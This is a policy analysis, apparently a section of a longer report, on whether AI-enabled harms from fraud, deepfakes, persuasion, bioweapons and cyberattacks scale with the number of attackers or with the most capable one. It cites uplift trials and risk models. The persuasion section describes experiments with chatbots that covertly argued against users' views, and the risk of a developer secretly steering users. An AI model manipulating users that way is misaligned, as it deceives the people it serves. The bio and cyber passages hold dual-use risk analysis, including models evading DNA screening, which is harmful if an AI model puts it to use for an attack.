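*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of misuse into three stages. At the *plausibility* stage, researchers ask whether a system can do the harmful task at all. At the *performance* stage, they ask how well it does the task, at what cost, and whether it improves on the alternatives. At the *observed use* stage, they look for people who do it in practice and record who they are, what they do and how often. The FBI's figures belong to observed use, so they don't measure uplift, which is a question about performance and usually takes an experiment to answer.

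Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or money. Goldstein and Sastry cite a 2023 paper by Hazell, whose title states that language models can effectively scale phishing campaigns aimed at particular people. But an attacker's profit depends on how many recipients fall for the message, and researchers can't ethically defraud the public to find out. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that researchers could instead arrange for AI to write some of the fake phishing emails that many companies already send their employees as training.

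They also describe a field experiment on a milder kind of impersonation. Kreps and Kriner sent letters, some written by people and some by AI, to 7,132 US state legislators, as if from constituents. Legislators answered the AI's letters only a few percent less often. So language models from 2023 or earlier could already pass for a voter nearly as well as a person could. But an office loses little by answering a letter, so the result may not carry over to requests for money.

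AI developers publish another kind of evidence, drawn from the accounts they close. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including scams and fraud, and influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that much of the activity consists of requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text or creating a website. This fits Herley's view of the scammer as someone running a business, with ordinary office work to do. AI could therefore lower a scammer's costs considerably without writing anything that looks like a scam.

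Such reports show that criminals use the models, but they are much weaker evidence of how common this is or how much the models help them. Goldstein and Sastry warn that undetected cases may differ systematically from detected ones, and that collecting more detected cases can make the bias worse. A developer also can't see what people do with another company's model, or with an open-weight model run on their own computers.

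### Sexual deepfakes and the missing profit motive

The limits on fraud don't help much when a teenager makes a fake nude image of a classmate. Herley's analysis is explicitly about money, which the teenager isn't trying to earn. The teenager has already chosen a target and doesn't need to recruit a mule, and the harm is done once other people see the image. The main obstacle used to be the skill needed to make a convincing fake, and AI removes that obstacle.

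The number of actors is probably a better guide to harm from images made to humiliate someone than to harm from fraud. A fraudster whose costs fall by half has a reason to look for more victims, but someone who wants to humiliate a particular person does not, so this harm is likely to grow mainly because more people become able to make the images. If criminals use the images for blackmail, the crime has to be profitable, as fraud does, and they have to find a way to collect the money.

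Sexual deepfakes also show that an additive harm can do severe and lasting damage to each victim, even though the total comes from many separate acts.

### Persuasion and reach

The effect of an influence campaign depends on how many people take in its message and how far the message moves each of them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) calls these steps "receive" and "accept". AI has become very good at persuading people who take in its message.

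*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes. They weren't told which they were talking to.

Ordinary members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and the AI by about 13. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation. In a separate test, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, and the AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

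For comparing one skilled campaign with many crude ones, the narrow range of these scores matters more than the AI's higher score. The best of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments scored an estimated 9.9 points, about twice the amateur average, and the AI scored a little under three times that average. A crude campaign could therefore match the AI's total effect by holding the attention of about three times as many people, and campaigns differ in reach by far more than that. Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness when the aim is to influence a large population.

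The AI's persuasiveness also came largely from the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Any campaign with access to the model can use this ability, so it gives no lasting advantage to the campaign with the most talented staff.

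The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

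The open conversation worked because people took part, which a campaign can't make them do. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters and got replies from 1.7% of them. If everyone who replied moved by 12.9 points, the average effect across everyone texted would be about 0.2 points, or about 0.03 points some months later if it faded as it did in the experiment. Doubling the response rate would raise that average as much as doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness.

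Tadepalli argues more broadly that AI persuasion has had no visible effect outside experiments. Some of the evidence is weak. Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms and then did worse than the polls had predicted, but many things affect an election, and advertisements don't test how well AI persuades in conversation. Foreign influence operations are a closer test. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on such operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, these are only the operations that OpenAI caught, and a successful one might be harder to catch.

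Openness also makes persuasion harder. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card, shown before the chat, that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues, by an estimated two points or more on each. A campaign is therefore less persuasive when people know what it is doing, but covert argument barely worked in the eight-week experiment.

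The most capable actor could also matter because it controls the model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer can gain influence by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access to them. A developer wouldn't have to text strangers, because users come to it. If a chatbot with 100 million users covertly persuaded 1% of them, that would be a million people. It is unclear whether such a small effect would last, but the harm would be the sum of many small changes caused by a single actor.

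### Actors or operations?

Spam is a clear case of additive harm, but here too a single group can be responsible for much of the total. Herley cites an estimate that one botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners $2.7 million. Shutting down that group would have removed more spam than arresting thousands of small spammers. The low earnings also show how little money a large volume of spam can bring in.

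The harm from spam or fraud depends more on the number and size of operations than on the number of actors. An operation is a series of attempts that share a method, a set of accounts or machines, and a way of getting paid. When every conversation needed a person, the number of people limited the number of operations, but that limit disappears if AI lets one person run fifty operations.

Operations can also depend on a common supplier. Herley thought that specialists who sell infrastructure to other criminals probably capture much of the value in cybercrime. Anthropic's August 2025 report on misuse describes a romance-scam bot that its maker sold through Telegram. Arresting the seller could interrupt all the bot's customers, at least until they found another bot, whereas arresting a customer would stop only one scammer. The users of a website that made sexual deepfakes for anyone who uploaded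 a photograph would likewise all depend on whoever ran it, even though each had their own victim and motive.

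## Do biological weapons depend on the best-equipped group or on how many can try?

A contagious biological weapon is the standard example of a harm that takes only one successful attempt. The danger might come mostly from either a few state laboratories or a great many people who each have a tiny chance of succeeding.

Sandbrink used a two-by-two table to show how language models and biological design tools could change who is able to cause harm with biological weapons, and how much. With neither kind of AI, most people can't get hold of a dangerous agent, and only a few actors could cause large-scale harm. With language models alone, more people could do what those few can already do. With design tools alone, the few could cause more harm than before. With both, more people could cause that greater harm. The table assumes that nobody adds safeguards, and in 2023 Sandbrink described most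 of these risks as speculative.

Language models can lower the barrier because they gather scattered knowledge, explain it at the reader's level and point out things the reader didn't know to ask about. They can do little to teach muscle memory, but Sandbrink expected them to supply other kinds of tacit knowledge, such as small, unwritten adjustments to a procedure and know-how spread across specialists in different fields.

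Design tools might raise the ceiling on how much harm a biological weapon can do. One hypothesis is that evolution forces natural pathogens to trade off how easily they spread against how deadly they are, a limit that a designer could try to avoid. Better design might also make weapons more predictable, and unpredictability is one reason governments have held back. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. A higher ceiling could therefore increase the number of governments that want such weapons, so the ceiling and the number of actors aren't fully separate.

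### When an agent can operate the tools

For years, design tools were too difficult for most non-specialists to use. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (February 2026), a reporter with a doctorate in neuroscience describes looking up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and making little sense of the results.

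AI agents may remove this difficulty. An agent is a language model that can plan a long task, run other software and adjust its plan as results come in. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* described how an agent could choose a suitable tool, prepare the inputs, run it and explain the output in ordinary language. The brief cites tests by the research organisation RAND in which agents could already do the first parts of this, choosing and operating several biological tools. An agent could lower the barrier by helping beginners use existing tools, even if it didn't advance biology.

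The same agent could raise the ceiling for an expert by linking several tools into one long design process. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents could also approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software, or help users restore abilities that developers had filtered out. Sandbrink's table used columns for language models and rows for design tools, but an agent that can operate design tools belongs in the cell with both.

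The tools have also improved. In 2023, Sandbrink described them as limited to proteins with relatively simple, single functions. By March 2026, researchers had published a model in *Nature* that predicts the effects of genetic variation and supports design at the scale of whole genomes. General-purpose models are also becoming good at work that used to require specialised ones. hugobowne, in *Section 2*, summarises tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's average score on predicting what a biological sequence does was above the 75th percentile of leading American specialists, though it didn't consistently match the 90th. By August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described a newer model as able to outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

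Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of the usual test questions no longer provide any information about new models. Models have recently improved mostly on the difficult tasks that researchers think matter for real-world risk.

All of this evidence concerns abilities that could help the best-equipped groups make worse weapons than they can now. Predicting the function of a sequence is much easier than designing a new pathogen that spreads among people, and whoever designed one would still have to make it and test it. The experts who spoke to Transformer doubted that even the best virologists could do this with the AI of early 2026. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concluded that the models fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, but less clearly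 than before, and that they could significantly help well-resourced actors.

### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, wanted to kill large numbers of people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Its lead biologist had a doctorate in virology, but its biological weapons failed. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used a chemical weapon.

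Sandbrink's account suggests that problems with understanding and laboratory work held back the cult's biological work. The lead biologist may have missed a basic fact about one of the agents, and the cult couldn't carry out a procedure even though it had the written instructions. Delivery was a third obstacle in the subway attack, which killed 14 people and severely injured 50. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that the cult hadn't worked out where and how to release the chemical. The original plan could have killed hundreds of people, and perhaps thousands, if it had worked.

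AI seems likely to help more with some of these obstacles than with others. Misunderstandings are the easiest to correct, and when Sandbrink tested ChatGPT in June 2023, it readily explained the point that the biologist may have missed. An assistant that could work out why an experiment kept failing might have helped with the laboratory work. That is harder to establish, and it is the main subject of the trials described below. Researchers know least about delivery, because most evaluations test whether a model can help someone make a biological agent rather than plan an attack.

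Aum's failure had other causes too, and a single case can't show which obstacle was decisive. It does show that money, a doctorate and a clear wish to kill weren't enough, and that a lower barrier matters to well-funded groups as well as beginners. Aum may have needed only a few pieces of good advice to succeed. If AI supplied that advice, the world could become much more dangerous even with only a handful of such groups.

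### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. From June to August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants any technique. The tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

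Only four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with language models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

The trial was much less informative than its size suggests, though sceptics can fairly cite it as a failure of AI to help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups. With only nine successes in total, they had roughly a one in three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. People who had the models were still ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they finished the task of growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a language model makes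 success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

The reason novices did poorly matters more for the future than the poor results. Better models could change the results a lot if novices failed because the models gave bad advice, but may change little if they failed because they lacked manual skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people with language models who ordered materials, only 29 used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed the task. The original count had made the hands-on work look like the problem, because it recorded 56 of the 60 as having ordered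 the right materials. Many of those 56 had also ordered wrong materials, and then used those.

If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. But this was one task of several, and nobody has yet shown that newer models help more novices complete the whole sequence.

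In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defense. They work at SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that carried out the reanalysis with RAND, so the two pieces aren't independent opinions. A trial in which about 94% of novices failed over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory also counts against their argument, though a determined group might not have a time limit.

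### The same novices at a computer

Language models make a far larger difference on tasks that need no laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biological problems from eight sets, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had no language models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

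The blogger thinkingaides points out in *Novice Uplift?* that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. In many cases the models did better alone than when novices used them. A person who doesn't know the field may reject good advice or fail to ask for it. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

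Trained biologists gain as well. In a trial reported in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared experts who wrote virology protocols with and without its models. hugobowne's summary gives average scores from 0.27 for the group without a model to 0.68 for the best-equipped group. The wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview* adds that plans written with only the internet contained 11.6 critical failures on average, compared with 4.3 with the new model. Despite this large improvement, a plan with four critical failures still doesn't work. There seems to be no comparable trial of trained biologists in a real laboratory, although they are the people most likely to turn a small uplift into a success.

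Both novice trials used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are now well over a year old. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found in July 2025 that only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported any such trial, with groups of eight to ten people. Evidence therefore arrives slowly, and developers have already replaced the tested models by the time results appear. Anthropic no longer waits for this evidence and, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, assumes that several of its models can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons.

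### Ten thousand new biologists a year

Even if AI gives many more people the skill to carry out a biological attack, it might make little difference if a lack of skill was never what prevented attacks. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, Transformer notes, yet attacks are extremely rare. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, concludes that having the skill doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use it.

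If the number of people able to make biological weapons has grown for decades without more attacks, lack of motive could be what limits attacks, and another million capable people might add hardly any attackers. This is the sceptics' best argument, because it is based on what people have done and requires no assumptions about what a model can do.

However, a record that looks very reassuring for 100,000 capable people is much weaker evidence about ten million. Suppose 100,000 people have had the necessary skill throughout the past 25 years, and none of them has started an epidemic. By the usual 95% standard, those 2.5 million person-years without a case rule out a rate above about 1.2 successful attacks per million capable people per year. The true rate is presumably far lower. But if AI gave ten million people the skill, a rate of 1.2 per million would mean twelve epidemics a year.

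The people who gain the skill may also differ from those who have it now. A doctorate takes years of patient work among colleagues, and anyone who finishes one has a career to lose. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, jefftk expects future attacks to differ from past ones because new technology will let different kinds of people act. The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* says attacks are rare mostly because of technical limits, and that many people and groups would be motivated if the means were widely available. Aum, for example, had the motive but lacked the skill.

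But an angry person without training already has easier weapons, and might not give up a gun for months of laboratory work that would probably fail. Skill and motive may also overlap more than the reply implies. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for risky biological research. These cases show that trained people are among those whose requests cause concern, though risky research isn't evidence of a wish to harm anyone.

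Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, tried to quantify the disagreement. The estimate covers only attacks by "lone wolves", meaning one to five people not working for a terrorist organisation or a state. It multiplies the number of people able to make a dangerous virus and avoid being stopped by the share who would try each year, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic and the number of deaths that would follow. Righetti then asks what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a complex virus and also helped them plan an attack.

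| Median estimate | Without this help from AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the newcomers are less inclined to try than trained biologists. So the estimate already allows for much of the sceptics' point about motive. It still gives 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, from a rise of less than one percentage point in the annual chance of an epidemic. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from about 7% to about 39%.

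These figures rest heavily on judgement. The 90% range for the higher yearly chance runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the median estimate without AI. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records) gave medians of 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it. In another survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift in the laboratory, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. They evidently think skill matters but is far from the only barrier.

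Active Site's trial found no rise in success close to ten percentage points, but it can't quite rule one out. The top of its 95% range for the core tasks corresponds to a success rate of about 17% with language models, compared with 6.6% without them. The models tested were also much weaker than today's.

### Which parts follow numbers, and which the ceiling

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled an attack as a chain of steps. Their model has a few very powerful actors and many weak ones, and the powerful are more likely to succeed at each step. If an attack happened, the culprit would probably be a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more common. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits.

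Suppose one state programme has a 90% chance of success at each step, ten thousand amateur groups each have a 30% chance, and the state and every group make one attempt. With ten steps, the state has a 35% chance of completing all of them, while the amateurs together can expect only 0.06 successes. With eight steps, the state's chance is 43% and the amateurs can expect 0.66 successes. With five, the amateurs can expect 24. Removing two of the ten steps is enough to change whom we should worry about most. AI could have the same effect by raising the amateurs' chance at each step from 30% to 40%, since they could then expect about one success even with all ten steps.

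The model also implies that the hardest step limits who can succeed more than any other. Montague (2023) used this point to reply that if one step is much harder than the rest, large programmes again become the main threat, however easy AI makes the others. The dispute over tacit knowledge is therefore partly about whether laboratory work is that step.

For diseases that experts can already make, then, the danger grows with the number of people who have both the skill and the motive. A dozen groups like Aum, each held back by a single obstacle, could add a great deal to it. Righetti's figures therefore understate the total, since they leave out such groups as well as states. almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes the security specialists Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that AI companies concentrate on the lone virus terrorist and neglect these groups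 and states.

The size of the worst possible attack depends on what the best-equipped group can do, because for now a pathogen worse than any in nature would probably need a well-equipped programme. If the design leaked, the number of people able to use it would matter too. Righetti's estimate of expected deaths from lone attackers rises from 14,000 to 50,000 a year when Righetti also assumes that AI helps find new dangerous viruses. The best-equipped group's capability and the number of capable people multiply each other's effect, so a policy that limits either also reduces the harm the other can do.

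### Why screening DNA orders works on both

Anyone who wants to turn a biological design into a physical agent needs DNA, which laboratories commonly order from manufacturers. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. Sandbrink considered screening a particularly effective defense because it operates where a digital plan becomes a physical object. The same checks apply whether the customer got the plan from a chatbot, a design tool or a textbook.

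Screening adds a step to the chain that stops most amateurs but few professionals, so it lowers the risk from amateurs more. Suppose each amateur group in the example has a 10% chance of getting past the screening, while the state has a 90% chance. The amateurs' expected successes over ten steps fall from 0.06 to 0.006, while the state's chance falls only from 35% to 31%. Screening therefore offsets some of the help that language models give beginners.

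Screening's effect on the ceiling of harm depends on whether it can recognise new threats. A database of known threats won't contain a newly designed pathogen, and Sandbrink warned that design tools would make harmful sequences that look unlike any known one. Companies would then have to predict what a sequence does, which takes AI similar to the design tools. The Frontier Model Forum cites tests from July 2026 in which upgraded screening tools caught some sequences that AI had reworked, though the tools will need continual updating. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that Transformer described in February 2026, models could design sequences that worked or sequences that evaded screening, but none could reliably do both, though more capable models have appeared since.

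Screening gives much weaker protection when some suppliers don't do it, and in the United States it has been largely voluntary. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would have required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but President Trump rescinded it before that requirement took effect. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory. According to Transformer, nobody in the country had to screen at the time. In June, the signatories of an open letter were still asking for legal requirements to screen orders and keep records of them.

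Even universal screening would do little against a government that makes its own DNA. According to a policy analysis reported in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other countries mostly have to deter a state programme.

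## Are cyberattacks a matter of scale or of skill?

Some harms from cyberattacks grow with the number of attackers, while others depend on how skilled the most capable attacker is. Suppose thirty ransomware gangs each lock the files of a hundred small companies, and each company loses $50,000. The losses total $150 million, and arresting half the gangs would roughly halve them. But perhaps none of the gangs could break into the control systems of a well-defended electricity company. The danger of a long blackout would then depend on whether anybody else had the skill, and arresting the gangs would not reduce it.

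### More skill or more work

AI can make attackers more skilled or let them do more of what they could already do. *Threat Models* (2024), a matrix by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, sets out what each effect would mean for different attackers.

| Attacker | With more expertise | With more scale |
|---|---|---|
| No technical background | Can do harm once inside a system | Learns that hacking is an option |
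| Technical, but not an expert | Can carry out a whole attack | Learns that hacking is an option |
| Specialist, such as a crime group | Can attack hardened targets | Can send personalized phishing in bulk |
| Cybersecurity expert | Can run a long campaign like a state's | Can find and rank targets faster |
| State | Can invent new kinds of attack | Can run far more campaigns |

Most of the gains in expertise lower a barrier to entry. For example, a crime group that learns to attack hardened targets gains an ability that others already had. Only the state's gain clearly increases the maximum harm an attacker can do. Another column of the matrix lists automated attack tools, which can turn one expert's skill into attacks at scale because thousands of beginners can use a tool that the expert built.

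The matrix contains no numbers, so it can't show which of these changes would do the most damage.

### Which factor does AI change most?

Murray and colleagues tried to estimate this with the model introduced earlier, whose four factors are the number of attackers, attacks per attacker, chance of success and damage per success. They applied it to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated yearly losses without AI, with the best models of October 2025, and with a future AI that could solve much harder tasks from two hacking benchmarks.

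With the 2025 models, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and they rose most in amateur phishing. Otherwise, there was no consistent pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

To estimate how much each of the four factors contributed to an increase, Murray and colleagues compared the logarithms of each factor's growth, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In the earlier example, AI doubled the number of attempts, made each one 50% more likely to succeed and raised the average loss by 20%, which together multiplied the damage by 3.6. By this method, the extra attempts account for 54% of the rise, the better success rate for 32% and the larger losses for 14%.

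No single factor mattered most in all nine scenarios, and the most important factor in one could be negligible in another, so AI appeared to help with both the quantity and quality of attacks. The number of attacks per attacker was never the largest contributor. The stated reasons were that more attacks would attract the police and that attackers lacked the infrastructure to launch them. This result is surprising given how easily software can repeat an attack, and events in 2026 make it look doubtful.

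The model also provides some evidence on whether AI lets attackers move up to harder targets. In the ransomware estimates, AI added more attackers against small companies but few against large ones. For critical infrastructure, attackers increased more at large facilities than at small ones, but successful attacks increased less.

This evidence is weak because human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had a language model simulate five experts. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the humans expected a much larger rise in losses than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger. Losses appeared to fall in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. The risk model also leaves out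 how defenders would respond and doesn't estimate rare, enormous losses separately. It is therefore better suited to cybercrime harms that add up across many attacks than to those that depend on a single success.

### Ten defenses and a thousand attackers

Large organizations rely on several defenses at once, such as passwords, firewalls and software that looks for unusual activity. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, modeled what happens when AI sends a very large number of independent attacks against such layers. If an attack has to get past n defenses and each fails with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability p^n. The chance that at least one of N attacks succeeds is therefore

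1 − (1 − p^n)^N

This is the at-least-one formula again, except that p is now the chance of getting past a single defense, not the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

In one of Lohn's examples, five attackers face ten defenses that each fail 43% of the time. The chance of a breach is only about 1 in 1,000. Each additional such defense stops 57% of the attacks that reach it, so it offsets a 2.3-fold increase in attackers. If the number of attackers rose a millionfold, to five million, 17 more defenses would keep the risk at or below its old level. If each new defense failed only 10% of the time, six would be enough.

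Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defenses can make up for exponential increases in attacks. Lohn acknowledges that each added layer can slow people down and cost money. Still, adding 17 layers is far easier than recruiting five million attackers.

By the same arithmetic, an attacker's skill can matter much more than the number of attackers. If an attacker facing ten defenses becomes twice as likely to get past each one, they become 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely to get past them all. This raises the expected number of breaches about as much as having a thousand times as many attackers would.

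| Number of defenses | Attack's chance if each defense fails 20% of the time | Attack's chance if each fails 40% of the time | Increase in attackers that would have the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 2 in 5 | 2 times |
| 3 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 16 | 8 times |
| 5 | 1 in 3,125 | 1 in 98 | 32 times |
| 10 | 1 in 9.8 million | 1 in 9,500 | 1,024 times |

For a small company with one defense, doubling the number of attackers is as bad as doubling their skill. For a company with ten defenses, one attacker from the 40% column is as dangerous as about a thousand from the 20% column. Whether scale or skill matters more therefore depends largely on the target. The number of attackers is a reasonable guide to the harm weakly defended organizations suffer, but a poor guide to the danger heavily defended ones face.

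Speed works much as skill does. In another version of Lohn's model, every defense eventually fails, but each delays the attacker and gives the defenders time to notice. Suppose ten such defenses, at present speeds, let 1 attack in 22,000 through undetected. If attackers became twice as fast and defenders didn't, about 1 in 150 would get through, which again has the same effect as having about 150 times as many attackers. If both sides doubled their speed, each attack would be as likely to get through as before, but attackers could make more attempts.

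### A hundred thousand attackers who learn

The attackers described so far learn nothing from failure. Lohn also considers attackers who can always get past a defense once they have broken it. They work through the layers one by one, and every attempt risks detection. When the defenders detect an attacker, they remove the attacker and repair every defense.

Lohn's example has 15 defenses, each of which takes 20 attempts to break on average, and a 5% chance of detection at each failed attempt. An attacker will fail about 285 times before getting past all 15, and the chance of going unnoticed every time is 0.95^285, or about 1 in 2.2 million. Lohn calculates that even with 100,000 such attackers, the chance of a breach is less than 5%.

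This figure is much too low, because it assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts, and among 100,000 attackers some will need fewer. At each defense, an attempt has a 5% chance of breaking through and a 5% chance of exposing the attacker, so the two are roughly equally likely to happen first. An attacker who has to get through 15 defenses therefore has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of doing so without being exposed. On average, about three of the 100,000 attackers would succeed, and the chance of at least one breach is about 95%.

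It would take about 21 defenses, not 15, to bring the chance back below 5%. Lohn's general point still holds, since six more layers would turn a near-certain breach into an unlikely one. But a defender who relied on the example and built exactly 15 would almost certainly be breached.

### When defenses fail together

The assumption that defenses fail independently is harder to repair. If ten defenses each fail 20% of the time, independently, an attack has about a 1 in 10 million chance of getting past them all. But if 1 attacker in 10,000 gets an administrator's password that opens all ten, an attack's chance of success rises about a thousandfold, and adding an eleventh defense that accepts the same password would barely reduce it. The number of attackers also matters again, because with 10,000 of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets such a password.

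Lohn also assumes the defenses are equally strong, which if anything overstates how many attacks get through. Two defenses that each fail half the time let through a quarter of attacks, while a perfect defense and a useless one have the same average failure rate but together let through none.

The attacks may not be independent either. Lohn notes that when a worm or botnet attacks a target, its attempts typically all fail or all succeed, because they are the same. Ten thousand copies of one AI agent may vary more than that, but they would share mistakes, as people who rely on the same chatbot do, and so would amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent attackers.

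Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, since defenders might be listening. In practice, criminals sell one another access to organizations often enough that Murray and colleagues devoted a scenario to these sellers. On the other hand, the model leaves out a benefit to defenders. When they fix a flaw after catching one attacker, no other attacker can use it.

Different organizations' defenses can fail together too, because many of them run the same software. A flaw in a widely used product may take great skill to find, but whoever finds it can attack thousands of organizations or sell it to people who will. Even where the harm from cybercrime grows with the number of attackers, a large share of it may trace back to a few skilled people.

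### Models on test networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on single hacking skills and on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps. The single-skill tests are becoming too easy. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of the tasks that models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

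The ranges are closer to a real intrusion. One simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The other simulates an industrial control system. No model completed it until May 2026, when Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

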